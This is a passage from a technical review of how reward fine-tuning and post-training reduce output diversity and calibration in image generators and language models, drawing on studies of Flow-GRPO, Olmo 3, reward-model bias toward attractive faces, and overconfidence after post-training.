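Twenty human raters also looked at 80 sets of images and picked which of five models best showed the variety that the prompts requested. Equally good models would each have received about 20% of the votes. For tone, untuned FLUX received 26.7%, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For style, FLUX received 18.2% and Flow-GRPO 8.6%. The losses are large enough for people to notice, although these raters, too, were judging variety and adherence together.

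*DanceGRPO* had earlier reported that human artists preferred the tuned version of FLUX to the original in a test on 240 prompts. That result is compatible with the tuned model giving nearly every picture the same gloss, because comparing two pictures for one prompt can't reveal a similarity across prompts.

### Training on adherence

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using GenEval's checks as a reward. For example, if the prompt asked for four giraffes, an image with three would receive a reward of 0.75. In separate runs, they rewarded the model for spelling the words on a sign correctly or for a high PickScore. They trained with and without a KL penalty, then tested image quality on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts. Their measures included DeQA, a network that rates technical quality and gives lower scores to images with distortion or damaged texture.

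| Reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | | | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.63 → 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Spelling | No | 0.59 → 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Spelling | Yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 21.72 → 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

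The gains on GenEval were largest where the original model was weakest. Accuracy on the relative position of objects rose from 0.24 to 0.99, and accuracy on counting from 0.50 to 0.95. Most of this seems to be real improvement rather than exploitation of the detector's flaws, because it carried over to new material. On object types left out of training, the overall score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. A model trained to draw two to four objects also got better at drawing five or six, from 0.13 to 0.48. On another benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, the score for positions in the picture rose from 0.29 to 0.54, while textures fell from 0.73 to 0.72.

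Without the KL penalty, image quality dropped sharply. GenEval doesn't measure beauty or finish, so an ugly picture of four giraffes scores as high as a beautiful one. With the penalty, the model reached the same GenEval score and kept nearly all of its technical quality, but training took longer. Liu and colleagues also report that some prompts still occasionally produced bad images that scored well.

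Training on PickScore without the KL penalty caused a different problem. The images converged on a single style, and different random seeds gave almost identical pictures. Quality scores stayed high, probably because the quality metrics measure much the same things as PickScore. The penalty prevented the loss of diversity in the examples shown. Liu and colleagues conclude that their method reduces quality and diversity very little, but they measured only quality, and their evidence on diversity consists of sample images.

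Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) later provided the missing measurement of diversity in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*. They generated 64 images per prompt and calculated the mean pairwise distance with DreamSim, a network trained to match people's judgements of visual similarity. On GenEval's prompts, the type used in training, diversity fell by about half, from 0.302 for the untuned model to 0.155 for a Flow-GRPO model with a GenEval score of 0.95. On DrawBench, which has other types of prompts, it fell by almost a third, from 0.274 to 0.189.

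That comparison used a single Flow-GRPO model. To see what the KL penalty could preserve, Passaro and colleagues also trained models with a faster method called RAM, using several penalty strengths and three random seeds per strength.

| Model | GenEval | Diversity, GenEval prompts | Diversity, DrawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.63 | 0.302 | 0.274 |
| RAM, β = 1 | 0.95 | 0.163 | 0.193 |
| RAM, β = 2 | 0.95 | 0.170 | 0.208 |
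| RAM, β = 3 | 0.95 | 0.184 | 0.214 |

At β = 4, the model no longer reached 0.95. So even the strongest penalty that allowed the full gain in adherence reduced diversity by about 39% on GenEval's prompts. When the model was trained on spelling at β = 5, diversity fell from 0.258 to 0.192 on prompts for signs, but only from 0.274 to 0.252 on DrawBench.

Some of the lost variety may have been mistakes. If the prompt is "a zebra to the right of a fire hydrant", an untuned model might put the zebra on the left, leave out the hydrant or draw two zebras. Correcting these mistakes makes the images more alike. But this can't explain the whole loss, because models with the same GenEval score kept very different amounts of variety. One training method left a variety score of only 0.095 on GenEval's prompts, while Passaro and colleagues reached 0.20 or more by adding a reward based on the whole set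 of outputs.

### Visible signs of over-optimisation

The best-known side effect is a glossy look. *DanceGRPO* describes images from models trained only on HPS as "oily", and Chen and colleagues found that such models tend to make everything smooth, shiny and overexposed. Their tuned models often produced bright colours even when the prompt asked for "low key" lighting or a black-and-white picture.

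Another sign is repetition. Chen and colleagues show nearly identical faces from prompts that asked for different people. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) shows characters that look almost the same and viewpoints that hardly change. Liu, Li and colleagues (*Beyond the Dirac Delta*, 2026) tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion on PickScore and found the same subjects and compositions recurring. In more extreme cases, the content becomes unrecognisable. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) calls this "semantic collapse" to distinguish it from a loss of diversity.

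The gloss comes at least partly from the reward model. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a tuned model responded to a prompt for minimalism with a shiny, overworked image. HPS-v2.1 scored it high, though a person would score it low. When they added the word "realistic" to the prompt of a glossy image, its HPS score fell. HPS can therefore penalize gloss when the prompt asks for realism, but it rewards gloss when the prompt doesn't mention it. Training on HPS for hundreds of steps encourages a model to add gloss to all its images.

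The repeated faces have a similar explanation. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that AI had generated all the faces, but half were real photographs. They analyzed only the real photographs, which they assumed were equally realistic. Participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even when asked to judge image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

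This bias can outweigh realism. Mannering and colleagues used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard that compared less attractive real faces with more attractive generated ones. The generated faces led by about 124 Elo points, which means they won roughly two comparisons in three. When the real faces were the more attractive group, they led by only about 12 points, although the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller in that test. Human ratings are the usual check on a reward model, but for portraits they share its bias toward attractive faces.

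Mannering and colleagues tested reward models on 100 photographs of faces, using software to strengthen or weaken each of 40 attributes, such as age, hair colour and attractiveness. Attractiveness was the attribute most closely linked to the score for four of the five models trained on human preferences, including PickScore and HPS-v2.1, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.68. The exception was ImageReward, at 0.30. Its training data came from people instructed to judge prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness rather than personal taste. Several of these reward models were built from CLIP, which showed no such preference, so the bias probably came from the human comparisons.

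Image generators can pick up the biases of the reward models used to tune them. When Mannering and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS-v2.1, its faces became more attractive, younger and more often female. In another experiment, they kept the generator's weights fixed and adjusted only the starting noise to raise the HPS score for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". For the image model PixArt-α, 20 adjustments raised the score from 0.284 to 0.348 but moved the image away from the prompt, with a classifier's estimate of the face's attractiveness rising from 0.15 to 0.87 out of 1.

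### Requests for a plain or unpleasant look

The conflict extends beyond faces, since an artist may want a blurred photograph, a gloomy room or clashing colours. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, took 300 ordinary image captions and had a language model rewrite them to request qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting or little detail. Image generators drew one picture from each original caption and one from its rewritten version. The researchers gave a reward model both pictures and the rewritten caption, and checked whether the picture that better matched that caption got the higher score. A large vision-language model judged which picture was the better match, and its judgements agreed closely with those of people.

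When the prompt asked for the less attractive of two pictures, CLIP chose correctly 91% of the time, PickScore 85%, ImageReward 76%, HPS-v2.1 57% and its successor HPSv3 only 38%. HPSv3 therefore usually scored the prettier picture higher, despite the prompt. The task can't have been too hard to understand, since CLIP is older and simpler. Guo and colleagues point to how HPSv3's developers selected their training data. Annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and only pairs with more than 95% confidence between annotators were used. This filter removes most cases where people's tastes differ.

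The same bias showed up with emotions. Guo and colleagues edited pictures of happy people to make the faces look angry, afraid or sad, and tried to leave everything else unchanged. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face above the happy one only 19% of the time. It scored the matching face higher 32% of the time for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP, an image-text model without preference training, did so 96% of the time for anger, 79% for fear and 95% for sadness.

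They also compared tuned generators with their base models. The DanceGRPO version of FLUX was trained on both HPS-v2.1 and CLIP, a combination meant to protect adherence. For about 64% of the rewritten prompts, its image matched the request no better than its image for the original caption did. It could still generate happy faces, but it usually failed to generate angry, frightened or sad ones when prompted.

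Results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium were less clear. Guo and colleagues tested two Flow-GRPO versions, one trained on PickScore and one on GenEval. When the prompt asked for an unattractive look, the PickScore version's pictures averaged 10.7 on HPSv3, compared with 6.5 for the untuned model, so they had become more conventionally attractive. But the number of prompts on which this version moved in the requested direction did not fall significantly. The GenEval version's pictures averaged 6.6, so adherence training had not noticeably shifted the model toward conventionally attractive pictures.

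The bias toward popular looks may be a sensible default, since most people who ask for a portrait would like it to be flattering. Guo and colleagues accept it when the prompt leaves the choice open, but object when a model keeps it after the user has asked for something else. A generator can make attractive pictures by default and still follow requests for a different look. Google's Nano Banana made attractive pictures from the original captions, and it changed their look far more than any other model tested when the prompt requested it.

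A better reward model might not restore variety, however. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* argues that flaws in the reward are only part of the cause, because the training objective also favours a narrow range of high-scoring images. *DiverseGRPO* likewise attributes the loss of variety to scoring each image separately.

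## How much diversity do language models lose, and at which stage?

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) was an early paper to measure diversity separately at different stages of training. It compared two versions of LLaMA 7B, a base model, trained to summarise Reddit posts. One had only supervised fine-tuning on reference summaries. The other had supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with PPO, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons.

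GPT-4 then compared each version's summaries with the reference summaries. The PPO version beat the references more often than the supervised version did, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which neither version had trained on. Both versions lost about the same amount of quality from Reddit to news, so PPO did not make the model more robust to the change on this task. In a second experiment, which tested instruction following, PPO's advantage was largest on prompts with several steps, which differed most from the training prompts.

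The PPO version was also less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. The PPO summaries of a given post were much more alike than the supervised ones, both in wording (length-adjusted distinct n-grams) and in meaning (embedding distance). Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, which suggests that the model had learned a common style. As a control, they drew 16 summaries of each post from the supervised model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. These summaries were at least as varied across posts as the supervised model's ordinary output, so selecting for high reward can't by itself explain the common style.

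However, a third measure, based on contradictions between outputs, showed no meaningful difference. Early tests on instruction following didn't either, perhaps because the metrics suit short texts better than long answers. The comparison also starts from the supervised model, so it leaves out any variety the base model had already lost in supervised fine-tuning. When Kirk and colleagues tried a stronger KL penalty, performance fell, as expected, but the variety of summaries for each post also fell.

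### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss of diversity from the base model onwards in Olmo 3, a model family whose developers published a version from every training stage. They compared 13 seven-billion-parameter models from three training routes.

The Think route's supervised stage used about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Think models then went through DPO on about 200,000 pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The Instruct models answer without first writing out their reasoning. Their route has the same three stages, but its supervised data came from a wider range of sources, and GPT models judged some of its roughly 260,000 DPO pairs. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

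Karouzos and colleagues gave the models 15 tasks covering summarising, programming, mathematics, following instructions, writing stories and answering questions on which people's values differ. They sampled 16 outputs for each prompt at temperature 0.6 and scored only the final answers. The table shows how much each stage changed the mean embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the tasks.

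| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct models both ended up with roughly a third of the base model's diversity. DPO, the only preference-tuning stage, accounts for 4 percentage points of the loss in one route and 23 in the other. Most of the loss happened before DPO began, so comparing only the base and final models would wrongly attribute that earlier loss to preference tuning.

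By the Vendi score, the base model gave about 3.4 effectively different answers out of 16, and the finished models gave about 1.8. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Think model scored 1.3, so its 16 answers were only slightly more varied than a single answer repeated.

The averages combine very different results across tasks. On CRUXEval, where the model predicts what a short program will output, the Instruct route lost 9% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning and another 63% in DPO. On HumanEval, where the model writes short programs, it lost 73% in supervised fine-tuning and 4% in DPO. On GSM8K, DPO raised the Instruct model's diversity by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37 points. Losses were especially large on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, where both finished models kept only 22% of the base model's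 diversity.

Neither sampling temperature nor output length explains the gap. At the settings Olmo's developers recommend for the base model, which include a temperature of 1, its average distance was 0.368, compared with 0.323 at the study's settings. Using the recommended settings would therefore make the gap somewhat larger.

### What the comparison can't separate

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different paths to the data. In their account, the Think model immediately learned a narrow range of answers because it had only two models as teachers. The Instruct model learned from more sources, so it still had variety for DPO to remove. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the Instruct model's supervised training started from the Think model's supervised checkpoint rather than the base model. That checkpoint had already lost 62% of the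 base model's diversity.

The Instruct figure of −38% therefore combines two rounds of supervised training, the second of which restored some of the diversity lost in the first. Nobody trained the base model on the Instruct data alone, so the loss from that data could be smaller or larger than 38%. The two routes also used different preference pairs. Testing whether DPO reduced the Think model's diversity only slightly because little was left would require training both models on the same pairs. All 13 models are also the same size and from one family.

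The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity partly because they hadn't changed much. They answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems correctly on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. GPT-4.1-mini chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time. Their rewards came from narrower training tasks and did not cover fiction, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning could produce an assistant as good as Think or Instruct while keeping 93% of the diversity.

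### Removing the reasoning text

Writing out the reasoning first could itself make a Think model's answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section, which forced the model to answer immediately. They conclude that this restored no diversity on any task.

The detailed figures support the conclusion for most of the tasks. On the 12 that don't involve summarising, the finished model's average distance was 0.118 both with and without reasoning, far below the base model's 0.313. The narrowing on these tasks must therefore lie in the model's weights. Without reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93% to 75%, and the share of HumanEval problems solved on the first try fell by 32 points.

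For summarising, by contrast, removing the Think models' reasoning doubled the distance on Reddit posts from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The distance also rose for both sets of news articles. But the summaries got worse, with the share of Reddit summaries that GPT-4.1-mini preferred to the reference falling from 38% to 13%. The added variety may be mostly poor summaries going wrong in different ways. The Think models had also been trained to answer after reasoning, so answering without it was unfamiliar to them.

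### Evidence from other models

A second model family lost diversity at every stage. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) compared four versions of OLMo-2-7B: the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. It measured diversity by putting earlier responses in a language model's context and calculating how improbable the next one was, so responses that repeat each other score low. Diversity fell from each version to the next on two sets of prompts, and all the preregistered comparisons were statistically significant. N-gram and embedding measures showed the same pattern. Reinforcement learning reduced diversity here but restored a little in Olmo 3's Think route, so its effect differs even between two generations of OLMo.

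Supervised fine-tuning reduces output diversity on its own. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) found this reduction across several model families. They included three models that had completed only pretraining (OLMo-2-13B, Mistral-12B and Pythia-12B), which helps isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning because many released models have already been through other post-training that could hide it. They attribute the lost diversity to the model neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting some of what it learned in pretraining.

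In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence that the data matters. They fine-tuned a model with 2.5 billion parameters on three equal-sized sets of about 200,000 short stories, covering 5, 14 and 48 topics. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the fewer topics the training stories covered, the fewer the model wrote about. Unlike the Olmo 3 study, this comparison is controlled, but it varies the range of story topics rather than the number of teacher models.

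The stages may also affect different kinds of diversity. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguished the spread of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished outputs, and found that supervised and reward-based training affected the two differently. A ranking of the stages by how much diversity they remove therefore depends on which kind researchers measure.

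### Larger models

Springer and colleagues found that larger base models wrote more varied fiction than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied fiction, even though larger models know about more places, people and kinds of story. They tested Qwen2.5 at four sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3 at four sizes from 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote many stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model then gave each story one-word labels for eight attributes, including genre, location and the main character's name. The diversity score was the average entropy of these labels, which is zero if every story gets the same label for each attribute and rises as the labels spread over more options.

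Scores rose with model size for base models but fell for instruction-tuned ones, so the gap between the two versions widened. The 2025 benchmark NoveltyBench had already reported this trend for ordinary prompts. Springer and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would get varied stories from the larger models. One prompt had the model brainstorm ideas before writing, and the other asked it to write several stories in the same context and make them diverse. Asking for several stories helped more, but neither method closed the gap with the base models. The instruction-tuned models' scores also still fell with size, except that Llama's stayed roughly flat when it wrote several stories together.

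Springer and colleagues attribute the trend to how closely a model fits its fine-tuning data. In their experiments, models wrote less varied stories when they predicted held-out fine-tuning data better, and also when they were fine-tuned on more examples. A larger model can fit the data more closely, so it may take on more of the data's narrowness.

The evidence for a trend with size is weaker than the evidence for a loss at each size. The Qwen and Llama comparisons used the companies' released models, so they combine supervised fine-tuning with whatever else the developers did, and they rest on one story prompt. Springer and colleagues' own models had supervised fine-tuning only, but covered a much smaller range of sizes:

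| Model size | Base model's entropy | After supervised fine-tuning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 1.38 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 1.83 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 1.68 |

The gap was wider in the two larger models than in the smallest, but it didn't grow steadily with size. Springer and colleagues also propose a training method that anchors the model's choice of subject to its pretraining. The 2.5-billion-parameter model kept most of its variety under this method, so the loss at that size isn't simply a result of teaching a model to follow instructions.

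### Counting only good outputs

None of this settles whether the lost variety was worth having, since nonsense can also raise a diversity score. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore propose effective semantic diversity, which counts only outputs that are good enough. For a set $\mathcal{P}$ of $K$ outputs, the simplest version is

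$$\mathrm{Div}(\mathcal{P})=\frac{\big|\{S(g): g\in\mathcal{P},\ V(g)=1\}\big|}{K}$$

$V(g)$ is 1 if output $g$ passes the quality test and 0 if it fails. $S(g)$ is the output's meaning, and outputs with the same meaning count once.

Programs are easy to check for both validity and diversity. Shypula and colleagues wrote 108 open-ended tasks that specify what kind of input a program receives and let the model decide what to do with it. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and always returns something. Two programs have the same meaning if they return the same results on all the test inputs, even if their code differs. If 20 of a model's 32 programs are valid but they compute only eight different things, the score is 8/32, or 0.25.

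This share depends on how many outputs a set contains, so they also define a version that averages over pairs. Oddly, this version counts a pair as different even when only one of the two programs works. A set of 16 identical working programs and 16 that crash would score 0.52, while a set of 32 identical working programs would score 0.

For stories, where quality and meaning are matters of degree, GPT-4.1-mini rates the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair on a scale from 0 to 1. A pair's score is the product of the two qualities, times one minus the similarity. If two rambling stories each have a quality of 0.4 and their similarity is 0.2, the pair scores 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.13. If two polished stories each have a quality of 0.9 and their similarity is 0.7, the pair scores higher even though the stories are far more alike, at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 0.24.

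Shypula and colleagues applied these measures to models based on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, at sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table compares preference-tuned models with supervised ones by effect size, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation. A positive number means the preference-tuned models were more diverse. By convention, an effect size beyond 0.8 in either direction is large.

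| Outputs compared | Diversity regardless of quality | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| All programs | −1.86 | +0.77 |
| All stories | −2.39 | +1.54 |
| Working programs only | −1.39 | −1.31 |

Preference tuning reduced diversity by the usual kind of measure but increased it when the measure also accounted for quality. As the last row shows, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more among programs that worked, but so many more of their programs worked that they still scored higher on the second measure.

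On programs, the models with reinforcement learning beat the supervised ones by 2.49, but the models with DPO alone led by only 0.39, which was not statistically significant. The result for stories depends heavily on GPT-4.1-mini, which rated both quality and similarity. If its ratings favour the polished style of post-trained models, that bias raises their scores twice, because the formula multiplies the two qualities.

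Shypula and colleagues also found that larger models had slightly higher effective diversity, which seems to contradict Springer and colleagues. The results again differ because effective diversity takes quality into account. Among post-trained models, the larger ones scored 0.42 higher on stories when the measure included quality, but 0.26 lower when it didn't. The lower score matches the direction of Springer and colleagues' result, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

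### How much of the loss was mistakes?

Karouzos and colleagues asked a similar question about Olmo 3, using six tasks whose answers a program can check. They measured the variety of all 16 outputs, then of the correct ones alone. If post-training only removed mistakes, the correct outputs would be as varied as before, so any loss of variety among them must have another cause.

They put that remaining share of the loss at 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP (short programming problems) and under 10% for HumanEval. But the averages in their appendix imply higher shares for several tasks. The table gives these averages for the base model and the finished Think model.

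| Task | All outputs, base → Think | Correct outputs, base → Think | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.196 | 0.333 → 0.187 | 95% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.051 | 0.135 → 0.050 | 70% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.089 | 0.196 → 0.064 | 65% |

The difference changes the conclusion for MBPP, because a share of 38% means that most of the lost variety was failed programs, while 65% means that most of it was among programs that worked. A separate measure, based on code structure, also fell considerably among correct MBPP programs, from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think. On HumanEval it fell only from 0.59 to 0.53, in line with the small share that Karouzos and colleagues report there.

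Even these figures are approximate. The variety of correct outputs can only be measured on prompts where a model produces at least two correct outputs, and a weak model does so mainly on easier prompts. The base model and the Think model are therefore compared on partly different prompts, especially in programming, where the base model often fails. The post-training data also overlapped with some of the test material for HumanEval and, to a lesser extent, IFEval.

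The order of the tasks still makes sense. IFEval's checks leave the content open, and the base model's correct answers were nearly as varied as its answers overall, so removing the incorrect ones could not have reduced variety much. In programming, attempts can fail in many ways, so removing the failed ones removes unwanted variety.

### Why both results can be true

The number of different good outputs depends on how many outputs are good and how much the good ones repeat each other. Suppose a base model writes 16 programs, of which four work and all four are different. After tuning, 14 work, but only six of them are different. The number of different working programs has risen from four to six, but the working programs have become much more repetitive. Shypula and colleagues' overall score reflects the increase, and the comparison of correct outputs in Olmo 3 reflects the repetition.

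The two studies also define variety differently. Shypula and colleagues' programs only had to run, so they could do anything. Correct solutions to an MBPP problem have to pass the same tests, so they should all return the same results and would normally count as one program under Shypula and colleagues' definition. Karouzos and colleagues measured how differently those solutions were written, which the other definition deliberately ignores. A model could therefore write programs that do a wider range of things while settling on one way to write each of them.

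Which measure is more useful depends on how people use the model. A person who asks once and takes the first answer gains from higher quality and never sees the alternatives. Repetition matters more when a user samples several answers, for example to take the most common of 16 answers to a mathematics problem. On algebra problems, the Think model without its reasoning and one of the RL-Zero models were each right about 49% of the time, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Taking the most common answer raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7.

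Repeated attempts can also erase a model's advantage in quality. With one attempt per problem on MBPP, the base model solved 24%, the Instruct model 38% and the Think model 44%. With 16 attempts, the base model solved 54%, slightly more than the Instruct model's 53%. The Think model still led with 58%, but its lead over the base model shrank from 20 points to 4.

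## What happens to a language model's calibration?

A wrong answer does less harm if the model shows low confidence in it, because someone can then check it. This works only if the model is well calibrated. Base models are usually well calibrated on factual and multiple-choice questions, but most of the post-trained models that researchers have tested are overconfident. It is less clear how much of this overconfidence comes from preference tuning and how much from other stages of post-training.

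### Calculating calibration error

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. In each bin, they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that are right. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

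Here $N$ is the total number of answers, $M$ is the number of bins and $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with 93% confidence, and gets 40 right. All the answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.40 − 0.93| = 0.53.

The ECE can depend on the choice of bins. Suppose another model gives 50 answers with 60% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 50 answers with 90% confidence, of which 30 are right. With separate bins for the two groups, the ECE is 0.30. With a single bin from 50% to 100%, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 75%, so the ECE is 0.

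ECE also doesn't measure whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the first model had given all 100 answers with 40% confidence, its ECE would have been 0, but its confidence wouldn't have helped anyone decide which answers to check. In an extreme case, Xiao, Hou and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B for calibration alone in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025). Its ECE fell to 0.0002, but its accuracy fell to 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options.

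The Brier score does take this ability into account. It is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. The table shows four ways a model could assign confidence to 100 answers, 40 of them right.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 93% for every answer | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 40% for every answer | 0 | 0.24 |
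| 70% for half the answers (35 right), 10% for the rest (5 right) | 0 | 0.15 |
| 100% for right answers, 0% for wrong ones | 0 | 0 |

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the Brier score as a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is $p$ and the model reports $c$, the expected score is $(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$, which is lowest, and therefore best, when $c=p$. A reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on the reported confidence, so it gives the model no reason to report its confidence accurately.

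### Where the confidence figure comes from

Researchers measure a model's confidence in several ways. For a multiple-choice question, they can take the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, rescale them to add up to 1, and use the highest. For a written answer, they can combine the probabilities of its tokens, for example by taking the geometric mean. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its confidence is 0.71.

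Researchers can also ask the same question many times, group the answers by meaning and use the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Other methods are to prompt the model for a numerical confidence rating or to look for phrases such as "I'm certain" and "perhaps" in its answers. These measures can disagree. For example, a model might give the letter B a probability of 95% while its written answer includes "I'm not sure".

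### Before and after post-training

In an early and influential example, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 plotted the model's confidence against its accuracy before and after post-training. The match was clearly worse afterwards. Xiao and colleagues credit the report with the first observation of this problem in preference-tuned models.

Hu and colleagues later measured the same change in openly available models, using the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers. The table shows their results on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question.

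| Model | Accuracy (%), base → post-trained | ECE, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2 → 14.2 | 0.07 → 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 → 29.8 | 0.02 → 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 → 39.8 | 0.02 → 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 → 47.8 | 0.04 → 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7 → 28.1 | 0.06 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 → 32.8 | 0.04 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 → 43.1 | 0.06 → 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7 → 37.7 | 0.06 → 0.19 |

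Accuracy rose or fell by at most three points in the Gemma and Qwen models, but ECE rose sharply in all of them. Post-trained Gemma-3-12B has almost the same figures as the worked example, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 93%.

Post-training raised the Gemma models' average confidence on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from about 40% to over 90%, but the 12B model's accuracy stayed at around 34%. Calibration also got worse on tasks where post-training made the model more accurate. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, the same model's accuracy rose from 54% to 63%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.02 to 0.33. The same post-training made the model much better at following instructions, raising its IFEval score from 19% to 77%.

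These figures reflect each developer's whole post-training process, not preference tuning alone, and Llama's much smaller loss suggests that the details of that process matter. Xiao and colleagues also found that Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B was fairly well calibrated, so they left it out of their main experiments.

### Confident errors on factual questions

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested written answers instead of multiple choice. It asked five pairs of base and post-trained models 22,267 factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects, and measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers. All figures are given for the base model first, then the post-trained one.

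| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Answers with at least 95% confidence | Share of those that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3 → 41.6 | 0.097 → 0.378 | 2,475 → 5,499 | 96% → 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9 → 37.9 | 0.042 → 0.400 | 1,935 → 6,908 | 97% → 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3 → 45.6 | 0.018 → 0.262 | 1,444 → 5,592 | 97% → 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7 → 47.6 | 0.017 → 0.264 | 1,746 → 5,326 | 97% → 89% |
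| Qwen3-14B | 51.0 → 43.4 | 0.066 → 0.371 | 2,831 → 8,788 | 96% → 77% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that the number of wrong answers with at least 95% confidence rose 10- to 35-fold, but this is partly because many more answers of any kind reached that level. The share of these high-confidence answers that were wrong is a fairer guide to what a user would experience. It was about 3% for the base version of Qwen3-8B and 26% for the post-trained version.

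The measure of confidence may also exaggerate the change. If a chat model answers in a full sentence, the predictable words around the answer can raise the average probability even when the model assigned a low probability to the name or date that matters.

Huang and colleagues also gave three post-trained models the same plain prompts as the base models, to see how much the overconfidence depended on the chat format. The base version of Llama-3-8B made 18 errors with at least 95% confidence, while the post-trained version made 637 in the chat format and 108 with plain prompts. Removing the chat format eliminated 85% of the extra confident errors for Llama, 66% for Qwen3-8B and 49% for Mistral-7B. The model's weights also matter, because the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models with plain prompts. But these counts don't support Huang and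 colleagues' conclusion that the weights account for most of the overconfidence.

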